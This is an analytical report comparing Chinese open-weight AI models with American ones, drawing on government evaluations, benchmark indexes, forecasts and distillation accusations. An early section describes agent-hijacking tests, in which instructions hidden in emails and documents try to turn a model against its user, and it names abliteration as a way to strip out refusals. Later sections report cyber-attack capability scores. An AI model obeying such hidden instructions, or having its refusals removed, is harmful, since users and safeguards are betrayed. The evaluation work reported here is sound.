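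GLM-5.2 did best at resisting agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the model will read, such as an email, to make the model obey them instead of its user. CAISI hid attacks drawn from 31 public methods in emails, calendar entries and documents, and none succeeded against GLM-5.2. When CAISI then used an automated system to devise attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the American closed ones. In this second test, the attacker had only one task and one place to hide the instructions.

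All of these tests measure what someone can do by prompting alone. CAISI warns that people who run an open-weight model themselves can remove its refusals, for example by altering its weights (abliteration). CAISI did not test versions with the refusals removed, so the refusal results are a lower bound on how easily people can misuse the model.

Resistance to hijacking is a partial exception, because the person running the model is the intended victim and has no reason to remove the protection. It could therefore be more useful in practice than a tendency to refuse harmful requests, although further training might accidentally weaken it.

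CAISI tested the American models in these experiments with their service-level safeguards switched on, including filters for particular subjects where the developer used them. It tested GLM-5.2 without such safeguards, as someone running a downloaded copy would. The comparison is fair to what users actually face, but it can't be used to separate the effects of training from those of the added safeguards.

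### Objections to the tests

Outsiders cannot inspect the questions in PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, so they cannot check whether the tasks are faulty or happen to suit American models. These two tests have a large effect on the result. Without them, V4 Pro's simple average across the other seven tests is only 1.4 points below Opus 4.6's.

CAISI's best answer is that it fixed its set of tests in advance, whereas DeepSeek chose which results to report. ARC-AGI-2 also comes from an outside group, the ARC Prize Foundation. V4 Pro also did poorly on CTF-Archive-Diamond, which CAISI built from challenges on a public training platform, though CAISI estimated that score from a subset of the tasks. The WeirdML team, working independently, found a similar lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests. The objection does show that the eight-month lag depends on CAISI's mix of tasks. A company that mostly needs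 science questions answered might see almost no lag.

The token budgets raise a smaller problem. CAISI allowed every model the same weighted number of tokens on each multi-step test, which prevents one model from winning by working far longer than another. But token prices differ between models, so a cheaper model could do more work for the same money.

CAISI's price comparison is easier to criticise. To choose an American model to compare with V4 Pro, CAISI removed those that did significantly worse on public tests or cost significantly more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. Removing the expensive models also removed the comparisons in which a cheap Chinese model would probably look best, so the result doesn't help a customer choose between V4 Pro and Opus 4.6.

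GPT-5.4 mini, though, is a sensible alternative for someone who wants V4 Pro's level of ability at the lowest price. It scored 749 points, against V4 Pro's 800. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of the seven tests that CAISI could compare, and its cost ranged from 53% less than GPT-5.4 mini's to 41% more. These figures cover only tasks that both models solved, so they leave out money spent on failed attempts, and the estimate of the lag does not take cost into account. The variation comes partly from how the companies charge. DeepSeek charged more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, at $1.74 per million tokens against $0.75. It charged about a fifth as much as OpenAI for input already stored, which lowers the cost of long tasks where a model rereads the same material.

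CAISI, which ran the tests, belongs to a government that competes with China, and NIST says that President Trump asked it to work with leading American AI developers. CAISI's first report on DeepSeek, in 2025, had a headline about "shortcomings and risks". In it, CAISI described DeepSeek's models as behind American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption.

The published procedures give some protection against bias. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 and ran them on servers it rented, using the settings Z.ai recommends. It reproduced Z.ai's results on two tests to check that it had set the model up correctly, and made the same check for V4 Pro on one test. For the mathematics tests, it used a special prompt from Z.ai, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI also reported results favorable to the Chinese models, including V4 Pro's low costs and GLM-5.2's resistance to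 hijacking.

CAISI's July ability tests favoured the American models in one way. CAISI used versions of GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview that the public cannot use, with service-level safeguards turned off so that refusals would not hide what the models could do. This is the right comparison for a government that wants to know how far ability has advanced, but it probably overstates the cyber gap between GLM-5.2 and the models that an ordinary customer of an American company can use.

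Outside estimates also show a lag. Britain's AISI put V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind on cyber tasks, a range that includes CAISI's four months for GLM-5.2. CAISI's estimate that V4 Pro is eight months behind overall is at the high end of published estimates, mostly because of the three tests on which V4 Pro did worst.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, a month after the model became available to download. It was quicker with Kimi K3. Moonshot released that model as a service on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and its British counterpart published a joint cyber assessment on 23 July, while Moonshot still controlled access.

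The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. CAISI's earlier report gave GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4% on this test, so a difference of two or three points may mean little. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the software that runs web programs in the Chrome browser. It awards partial credit for steps towards a full attack. The last step is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 never reached this step, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

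UK AISI and CAISI also tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network with about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the most capable American models reached step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the best closed models had completed it in six or seven out of ten. The two institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. The simulation has no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

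It is uncertain how far Kimi K3 trails the top American models. Its combined cyber score is based only on ExploitBench, because the way the testers had to access the model limited what they could run. The comparison group is also unclear, because *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports an average of 76.2% for the top American models without naming them. Mythos Preview scored 57.2% in CAISI's previous report, so the group presumably includes stronger models, but readers cannot tell whether those were public.

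CAISI followed with a cyber assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.3 on 17 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, an Anthropic report by Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), states that CAISI ranked it the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Epoch AI also used GLM-5.3 to put open-weight models six to seven months behind on cyber, as Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. By 6 December NIST had listed no evaluation of Kimi K3.1 Pro, so GLM-5.2, from June, was still the newest Chinese model with a published CAISI comparison to the overall American frontier.

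## Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro

In 2026, Moonshot came within three points of the best public closed model on the Artificial Analysis index with Kimi K3 in July and again with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. By early December, K3.1 Pro was 18 or 19 points behind. Newer American models account for six or seven points of the increase. The other nine appeared when Artificial Analysis switched to a new version of its index, four days after Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro.

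### Kimi K3 in July

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than any open-weight model before it. It is a mixture of experts, which means most of its weights sit in 896 separate blocks (the experts) and the model picks 16 of them for each token. Only 104 billion weights are used to produce each token, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3*.

In its 16 July announcement, Moonshot wrote that K3 "still trails the most powerful proprietary models", naming Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the same sentence claimed "frontier-level performance" (Kimi, 2026). Axios used similar wording in its headline, *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), but cautioned that people had had the model for only a few hours and that early benchmarks might overstate its performance.

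Artificial Analysis (2026) published its results a day later. K3 scored 57, against 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol, which made it third overall and roughly equal to Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It did particularly well at office work. On AA-Briefcase, a private test in which models work through long business projects with thousands of files, only Fable 5 beat it. That result is evidence against the view that open-weight models do well only when their developers can see the questions. When K3 didn't know a fact, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining 51% of the time, up from 39% for its predecessor, Kimi K2.6.

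*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) found that in Moonshot's own table of 35 tests, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the tests measured vision or agentic work, and none covered cyber skills, biology, long documents or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, which Moonshot left out, K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

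The testing conditions in that table also varied. Moonshot ran K3 in its own software on some tests and in Anthropic's on others, and it copied many rivals' scores from public leaderboards. On at least one test, Opus 4.8 answered whenever Fable 5 refused a request, so Fable's score partly reflects a weaker model's answers. The software seems to have made little difference to K3, at least on the coding test DeepSWE, where it scored 67.5% in Moonshot's software and 67.3% in the software behind the public leaderboard.

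K3's lag behind closed models depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, the lag is 37 days, measured from Anthropic's release of Fable 5, the first closed model to score at least 57, to K3's announcement. On ECI, scaling01 places K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro with a preliminary score of 155.5, a lag of 4.4 months. By scaling01's count, agentic tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time, and Moonshot had trained K3 with an emphasis on long agentic work.

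Both lags end at Kimi K3's announcement. Moonshot had promised the weights by 27 July, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) reports that it released them with a technical report and some of the software it uses to run the model. Counting to 27 July adds 11 days to each lag. The leader also changed during those 11 days, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, whose launch Artificial Analysis covered on 24 July. In early August, Artificial Analysis ranked Opus 5 first with a score of 63, after a small update that raised scores slightly.

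### More training on the same model

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 99 days after K3. The two models have the same size and design. Moonshot describes K3.1 Pro as K3 with much more post-training, mainly reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. The tasks came from hundreds of fields.

K3.1 Pro scored 55 on version 4.3.2 of the index (Artificial Analysis, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*). In *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, the programmer Willison (2026) compared this with 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. He wrote that only Opus 5.5 was ahead of it, and that no open-weight model had scored so high relative to the frontier before. But Artificial Analysis ranked it fourth, so two models besides Opus 5.5 must have scored 55 or just above.

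K3.1 Pro's score of 55 is not directly comparable with the 57 that K3 scored in July, because the two scores come from different versions of the index. The journalist Franzen (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that K3 scored 44 on version 4.3.2. K3's score fell because the index had become harder. In September, Artificial Analysis had added a more difficult coding test, Terminal-Bench 4.0, with a weight of 10%. K3 scored 13% on it, compared with the 88% Moonshot had reported for K3 on the earlier Terminal-Bench 2.1. If the old test had carried the same weight, that swap alone would have lowered K3's index score by about 7.5 points.

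The same test favored K3.1 Pro, which scored 67%, 54 percentage points higher than K3. The test makes up 10% of the index, so this rise added 5.4 points, about half of K3.1 Pro's 11-point gain over K3.

Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests a model on 66 command-line tasks and uses automatic checks to decide whether it has succeeded. Moonshot reported 65.7% for K3.1 Pro, 66.4% for Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. Artificial Analysis ran the test independently and got 67.2% for K3.1 Pro, which put it first. The two results for K3.1 Pro agree closely. Artificial Analysis gave each model three attempts at every task, so 67.2% means 133 successes out of 198, and Moonshot's figure would correspond to 130. One task is worth 1.5 percentage points, so the 0.7-point gap between K3.1 Pro and Opus 5.5 in Moonshot's table is less than half a task. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* now also lists a version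 4.1 with the same tasks and updated checks, so these scores may still change.

The jump from 13% to 67% is harder to interpret. On Moonshot's unpublished in-house test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro improved only from 56% to 61%. In independent tests that Franzen reports, it gained two points on the CritPt physics test, two on the scientific coding test SciCode and five on Humanity's Last Exam. Perhaps K3 already had most of the coding knowledge but kept failing on something specific that further training could fix, such as running commands reliably under tight limits. Training on tasks much like those in the public test would produce the same pattern. The office-work results slightly favour the first explanation, since K3.1 Pro also rose by 312 points on GDPval-AA, a chess-style rating of performance on professional tasks, to reach 1,846, just behind Opus 5.5 at 1,866.

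Evidence from users supports the same conclusion. The testing platform Arena ranks agents using more than 17,500 sessions in which people gave them long tasks of their own. *月之暗面开源Kimi K3.1 Pro，登顶Agent Arena开放权重模型榜* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), reports that K3.1 Pro's score for running commands reliably rose from −4.5% to +7.9%, and that users praised it more and complained less. But its score for users confirming that the task was finished barely changed, from +3.8% to +3.9%. K3.1 Pro came first among open-weight models but 13th overall, a much less favorable result than fourth place.

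### The new version of the index

On version 5, which Artificial Analysis introduced on 27 October, K3.1 Pro scored 46 and trailed Opus 5.5 by 12 points, up from 3 on the previous version. Artificial Analysis described the result in its heading as a widening of the open-weights gap, although it had compared the same models a few days apart. GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon had each been 2 points below K3.1 Pro on the previous version, and were now 11 and 4 points above it, respectively.

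Raschka, who keeps a public gallery of model designs, stores scores from the two versions of the index in separate fields because a change between them may reflect the tests as much as the models (*aa intelligence index*, 2026).

The index is a weighted average of tests, and four of them account for almost all of the 12 points.

| Test | Questions private? | Weight | Opus 5.5 | K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap |
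|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | no | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 |
| HLE-Diamond | no | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | yes | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 |
| CritPt v2 (hard subset) | yes | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 |

Together they add up to 11.5 points. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, provides the K3.1 Pro figure for FrontierCode, and Artificial Analysis provides the weight of each test.

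The two tests with public questions account for 6.9 points of the 11.5-point gap and the two private tests for 4.7, so the larger share of private tests in version 5 does not explain most of it. The tests' newness may matter more than their secrecy, since developers had had little time to practise on any of the four.

The strangest result is on HLE-Diamond, a cleaned-up selection of 1,000 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. On the original exam, Franzen reports 61% for Opus 5.5 and 52% for K3.1 Pro. On HLE-Diamond, Opus 5.5 rose to 68% and K3.1 Pro fell to 37%. K3.1 Pro's drop could be explained by training on some of the original questions or close copies of them. But HLE-Diamond also gives half its marks to factual knowledge, and a change in the mix of questions could hurt one model more than another.

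Unlike Terminal-Bench, FrontierCode 2.0 measures whether the maintainer of a real software project would accept a model's change. One serious fault reduces the score for an attempt to zero. K3.1 Pro leads all models on Terminal-Bench 4.0 but scores 25.5% on FrontierCode, below the 28% scored by DeepSeek's much cheaper V4.1 Flash. It is apparently easier to train a model to write code that passes tests than code that a maintainer would accept.

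Version 5 is probably the better guide to difficult work, because its tests are newer and the best models are further from a perfect score. But the 12 points also depend on how Artificial Analysis chose and weighted the tests. It dropped GDPval-AA, on which K3.1 Pro had nearly tied with Opus 5.5, and gave science a quarter of the weight. A company that wants to automate routine work in business software would learn more from AutomationBench-AA, on which Franzen reports 73% for K3.1 Pro and 70% for Opus 5.5.

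### Early December

Both leading American companies released new flagships in November. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra, which puts it at about 62. According to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), it passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at 60, and Opus 5.5, at 59. Claude Fable 5.2 took first place with 65, as Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* shows.

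| Date | Index version | Best closed model | Best Kimi model | Score gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5, 60 | K3, 57 | 3 |
| 23 October | 4.3.2 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | K3.1 Pro, 55 | 3 |
| 27 October | 5 | Claude Opus 5.5, 58 | K3.1 Pro, 46 | 12 |
| Early December | 5 | Claude Fable 5.2, 65 | K3.1 Pro, 46 to 47 | 18 to 19 |

On 4 December, EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) still reported a smaller gap, giving K3.1 Pro 46 to 47 points and placing it 11 to 12 points behind the leading closed models. The score is right for version 5, but the gap matches the one to October's leaders, Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. It also says that K3.1 Pro at times ranked fourth, which was its position on version 4.3.2.

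A separate test supports the larger gap. SemiAnalysis launched GDPx on 1 November, with 206 very hard tasks in eleven fields such as chip design, law and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 26 November GPT-6.2 Astra led with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 had 16.4%. The best model from any other company was Gemini 4 Carbon, fifth with 10.9%. Another Gemini model came sixth with 10.1%, so any Chinese model on the list scored at most that, about half of Astra's result. Safety filters blocked Astra and Fable 5.2 on some of the cyber, biology and alignment tasks, so the difference in ability is probably larger than the scores suggest.

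K3.1 Pro had a clear lead among Chinese open-weight models. When version 5 appeared, the best models already available to download were DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3, both at 32. Kimi K3 was also available, so it can't have scored higher than 32, which means the extra post-training added at least 14 points on this version. Publishing K3.1 Pro's weights cut the gap between the best closed and downloadable models from 26 points to about 12 in a day.

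No other Chinese developer seems to have come closer by 6 December. Franzen lists Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro among the models that K3.1 Pro overtook in October. Alibaba's November model did not reach the top six on GDPx. Z.ai was expected to release GLM-5.5 in November, but EconoTimes reported on 28 November that the launch might slip to 2027.

### The Kimi models against the four tests

Neither model passes the best-model test. Both were three points below the top score when they were announced. Opus 5 had raised the top score by the time K3's weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was at least 12 points behind on the day of its release, on the version of the index in use that day. If a three-point difference counts as a tie, K3.1 Pro could be called level with the frontier on 23 October, but it was not yet available to download.

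The result of the one-company test depends on the version of the Artificial Analysis index. K3 passed in July if Google counts as a leading company, because no Google model matched its score of 57. K3 also scored higher than SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5, at 54, and Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, at 51. In October, K3.1 Pro beat the flagships of both OpenAI and Google on version 4.3.2, but four days later it trailed both on version 5. On a forecasting question that named the index but not the version, K3.1 Pro would have gone from passing to failing before its weights were released, without any new American model causing the change. By December, the lowest-scoring flagship from the top three American companies was Gemini 4 Carbon, which was 13 or 14 points above K3.1 Pro.

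K3's lag was 48 days on the Artificial Analysis index, measured to the promised release date, and about 4.7 months on the preliminary ECI score. For K3.1 Pro, EconoTimes reports a lag of 93 days on the Progress Index, Artificial Analysis's new scale for tracking models over time. The article doesn't name the American model that K3.1 Pro matched. If the 93 days are measured to the announcement, the lag to the release of the weights was 105 days, or about three and a half months. K3.1 Pro would then pass the lag test if the limit were four months, but not if it were three.

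There is less evidence for the dangerous-capability test. K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in six or seven. K3.1 Pro scored 64% on the Artificial Analysis cyber index, compared with 41% for K3, according to Franzen's table. Moonshot removed cybersecurity data from K3.1 Pro's training to limit misuse, and it rates the model below the most advanced closed models on cyber tasks.

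### What a download involves

Europa Press' *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) reports that the weights of K3.1 Pro have been on Hugging Face since 4 November. Moonshot stores K3's 2.8 trillion weights in a compact format of about four bits each, so they take up roughly 1.4 terabytes, and K3.1 Pro is the same size. Running the model is harder than downloading it, because all the weights have to stay in fast memory. Each token uses only a few of the experts, but the next token may use different ones.

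Eighteen chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each would be enough to hold the weights, with little memory left for the text the model is working on. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips for K3, linked by very fast connections. The extra chips are for efficiency, since spreading the experts over many chips lets a host serve more users at once. A university or medium-sized company could rent such a system, but an individual with a good gaming computer could not run the model at a useful speed.

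Much smaller models are closer behind than their size suggests. In August, Willison noted that Qwen 3.8 27B had scored 52 on the index, one point less than GLM-5.2, which has 28 times as many weights. At four bits each, the Qwen model's 27 billion weights take up about 13.5 gigabytes, which fits on one graphics card.

Moonshot's licence lets anyone use, modify, fine-tune and redistribute K3.1 Pro, subject to two conditions, according to Europa Press. A company that offers the model to others as a service and takes in more than $20 million a year must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot. A product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must show the name "Kimi K3.1-Pro" in its interface. These conditions affect hardly anyone except large cloud companies. Moonshot could in principle use the separate agreements to require hosts to monitor for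 misuse, but the reported conditions concern money and attribution.

Most people will use K3.1 Pro through a host. Moonshot charges $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, a third less than it charges for K3 and half the price of Opus 5.5. OpenAI charges the same for GPT-6.2 Sol, so K3.1 Pro's price is less of an advantage than it seemed in October. GPT-6.2 Sol scores 57 on version 5, 11 points more than K3.1 Pro scored when that version launched. K3.1 Pro also used 150 million tokens to complete the tests in version 4.3.2, against a median of 87 million for comparable models. The stronger reasons to choose K3.1 Pro depend on holding the weights, such as being able to keep data in-house or adapt the model.

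Eleven companies offer K3 through an API, and quality may vary between them. Moonshot warns that K3's output can become very unstable if the surrounding software does not pass the model's earlier reasoning back to it, or if a user switches to K3 from another model mid-session. Artificial Analysis now runs an index that measures how much of an open-weight model's accuracy each host preserves.

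## Forecasts for 2026 and the causes they relied on

Forecasts that Chinese models would stay some months behind did better in 2026 than forecasts that one would take the lead. A measured lag implies a rough forecast, because it shows how fast the closed frontier is moving and so how much the next open-weight model has to improve. Whether that model improves enough depends mainly on the developer's access to chips and to the outputs of American models.

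### From a lag to a forecast

In May 2026, Epoch AI put the gap at 8 points and the lag at four months. If both figures are right, the closed frontier moves about 2 points a month. Suppose an open-weight developer replaces its best model after three months. The frontier has moved 6 points in the meantime, so the successor must gain 6 points just to keep the gap at 8, and 14 points to close it. In general,

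new gap = G + r × T − g

where G is the old gap, r is the frontier's speed in points a month, T is the number of months until the successor arrives, and g is the successor's gain. A gain of 10 points would leave a gap of 4 points, or two months.

The speed is uncertain. Epoch AI's longer-run figure of 14 points a year is only about 1.2 points a month, and at that speed the successor must gain 3.5 points to hold the gap and 11.5 to close it. Kimi K2.6 fits the slower figure well. It scored 3.4 points higher than Kimi K2.5, released 83 days earlier, while the best closed score rose by 3.5, so the gap hardly changed. Kimi K3's preliminary score was another 3.9 points higher. Anyone forecasting a tie on this index in 2026 had to expect either a gain about three times the usual size or a pause by the American companies.

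A developer could also close the gap over several releases. To close 8 points in a year, it would have to gain two thirds of a point more than the leaders each month. If the frontier moves at 1.2 points a month, the developer would have to improve 57% faster than the leaders for the whole year.

This calculation assumes that progress is smooth and scores are exact, and it can't account for a change to the index like the one Artificial Analysis made in October. A developer may also finish a strong model and choose not to release its weights.

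The biggest omission is a possible link between r and g. If Chinese developers learn from American models, a faster frontier gives them better models to learn from, and the lag in months can stay constant while the gap in points grows. If they depend mostly on their own chips, a faster frontier leaves them further behind in both months and points.

### The forecast of a Chinese lead

In its State of AI Report, Air Street Press (2025) predicted that within a year a Chinese lab would overtake the American-dominated frontier on a major leaderboard, such as LMArena (now Arena) or Artificial Analysis. The prediction could come true without the lab publishing any weights.

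State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) counts the prediction as a hit because Kimi K3 reached first place in July on WebDev, Arena's web development leaderboard. The same entry describes this as a lead on one task leaderboard, "not overall or sustained model supremacy". An earlier State of AI Report page, *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, had set a higher bar, requiring a result that covered broad ability and survived routine leaderboard updates. It stated that "a narrow subtask win does not clear the bar".

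The prediction failed by that earlier standard. Kimi K3 came third on the Artificial Analysis index. In October, *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) described the frontier as a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, with Anthropic leading on Artificial Analysis and Google on Arena.

State of AI Report based its prediction on how small the margins had become. DeepSeek's R1 had scored 79.8% on the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, compared with 79.2% for OpenAI's o1, and led by less than a point on MATH-500 and SWE-bench Verified. The report argued that with a gap that small, an overtake becomes "a matter of release timing". But all three tests are public, and R1 came out when the WeirdML team's estimate of the lag was at its lowest.

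A year earlier, the State of AI Report had correctly predicted that an open alternative to o1 would surpass it on a range of reasoning tests. That was a much easier forecast because o1's performance was fixed, and a follower with any steady lag would eventually reach it. To top a leaderboard, a follower has to overtake the leading models while they keep improving.

The report's 69 self-graded forecasts since 2018 comprise 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a strict hit rate of 48%. Regrading the Chinese prediction as a miss would lower the rate to 46%. None of the nine forecasts for 2027 is about a Chinese lab's rank, but one is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed frontier model. No trend line accounts for such a theft, which could eliminate the lag behind that model overnight.

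### Forecasts of a continuing lag

Chinese technology leaders were more cautious than their foreign admirers. eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reported in January that they were tempering expectations in the race with the United States.

If the eight-month lag in CAISI's May evaluation holds, a Chinese model will match GPT-5.5, released on 23 April 2026, in late December. Extrapolating from DeepSeek V4 Pro's score gives a later date. V4 Pro, released in late April, scored 460 points below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale. At the recent American pace of 54 points a month, Chinese developers would need eight and a half months to close that gap, until early January 2027. At 46 points a month, they would close it in late February.

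Whether the forecast has been met so far depends on the index. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3 was roughly level with GPT-5.5 in July, half a year earlier than forecast. On ECI, K3's preliminary score was 2.7 points below GPT-5.5's. The forecast was based on CAISI's scale, and it can't yet be checked there because CAISI has not published an overall score for K3 or K3.1 Pro. K3.1 Pro improved so much on K3 that the forecast date of February 2027 now looks late, although Chinese models have done worse on CAISI's private tests than on most other tests.

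In May 2026, Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei gave an estimate of six to twelve months for cyber. As an estimate of the lag, that was about right or slightly too long, since AISI and Epoch AI later found a lag of between four and seven months. As a deadline for matching the closed models of May 2026, it runs from November 2026 to May 2027. GLM-5.3 came close on at least one test before November 2026. Z.ai reports that it scored 54.4% on ExploitBench, compared with the 57.2% CAISI measured for Claude Mythos Preview, though the two ran the test separately.

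Developers can misjudge their own models too. In *GLM-5.3*, the page that accompanies the weights, Z.ai writes that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as the company scaled up post-training. A correct forecast of the general lag could still have missed this rapid growth in cyber ability.

### Distillation

To distil a stronger model, a developer sends it many prompts, saves the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. The weaker model learns from the answers how to do tasks it would rarely get right by trial and error. American companies and officials say Chinese developers have done this on a very large scale.

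In February 2026, Anthropic made the first detailed accusation of distillation, claiming that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026). TechInformed reported that MiniMax accounted for more than 13 million exchanges and Moonshot for more than 3.4 million, which leaves a small share for DeepSeek. In June, Anthropic told two senators that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fake accounts to obtain 28.8 million exchanges, Tom's Hardware reported. *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026) reports that by September Anthropic had linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and that OpenAI said users connected to Moonshot had tried to extract its models' reasoning.

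Anthropic's evidence comes from its own records. It attributed the Moonshot traffic partly through request metadata that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to requests for comment in February.

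Outsiders can't inspect those records, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses. But some of the evidence comes from China. Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip* (2026) draws on more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. They show Chinese organisations using the output of leading American models to train domestic ones, in increasingly sophisticated ways. This is strong evidence that the practice is common, though it does not confirm the number of exchanges for any one company.

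The exchange counts don't show how much distillation helped. If the average exchange with Moonshot ran to 2,000 tokens, 23 million exchanges would total 46 billion tokens, about 0.35% of the 13 trillion that OpenAI reportedly used to train GPT-4. Moonshot could not have built Kimi K3's general knowledge from so little text. But post-training needs far less data, and a few billion tokens of good examples could make a large difference to how a model plans a long task or uses tools.

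Distillation mostly keeps the lag constant. A developer can't collect answers from a model until its owner offers it to customers. MiniMax's quick switch suggests that copying can start as little as a day later, and most of the remaining lag is then the time it takes to train and release the new model. If the frontier speeds up, the developer gets better models to copy sooner and can stay roughly as many months behind as before. Distillation alone is unlikely to put the developer ahead, except perhaps by combining the strengths of several models.

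Safeguards against distillation should therefore lengthen the lag. Constantin, citing Reuters, reports that these safeguards slowed Moonshot's work and that the company began distilling Google's and Meta's models because OpenAI's and Anthropic's had become harder to copy. Moonshot, Google and Meta did not immediately respond to Reuters. The switch may not set Moonshot back much, since Google's best model was not far behind its rivals' in early December. As long as one leading company's models remain easy to copy, the others can do little to lengthen the lag.

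### More training on an unchanged model

Z.ai made GLM-5.3 from the same base model as GLM-5.2 and states that every improvement came from post-training. The company had results by mid-August, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. The table shows percentage scores reported in *GLM-5.3*. The last column shows how much the odds of success rose, which makes gains easier to compare between hard and easy tests.

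| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | 4.6 | 28.3 | 8.2 |
| AutomationBench | 26.2 | 48.2 | 2.6 |
| DeepSWE | 46.2 | 66.9 | 2.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 81.0 | 88.2 | 1.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 54.7 | 62.5 | 1.4 |

The odds rose by factors of 1.4 to 8.2, depending on the test. They would have risen by the same factor on every test if post-training had raised one general ability and all the tests had the same slope. Epoch AI's formula could still fit both Terminal-Bench results with a single ability score, but only if the newer test had a slope nearly four times as steep. It seems more likely that the training improved long command-line work a great deal and knowledge only a little. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gains over K3 had a similar pattern.

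Gains like these can close most of a gap on an index made up mainly of agentic tasks. GLM-5.3 scored 1,769 on GDPval-AA, a rating of professional work, ahead of Claude Fable 5 at 1,743 and GPT-5.6 Sol at 1,730. A broader index would show less improvement.

Post-training also shortens the wait between releases, because the developer doesn't have to repeat the initial training. American companies can do it too, so it narrows the lag only if Chinese developers gain more from it. That may have been true in 2026 if they had started later and had more easy improvements left. I doubt this advantage will last, since the easy improvements run out.

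Z.ai has continued to release models of about the same size. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it released GLM-5.4 on 23 November, building on an existing model with 750 billion weights, and says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models with two to three trillion weights. Its planned flagship, GLM-5.5, has about three trillion weights, so it needs a new base model and far more computing power.

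### Efficiency and competition

Moonshot claims a 2.5-fold gain in efficiency. If that gain applies to training, the company could now do with 100,000 chips what would once have taken 250,000. This would help most with a shortage of chips, but it closes the gap only while rivals lack equally good methods, and American developers can read the technical report that Moonshot published with K3.

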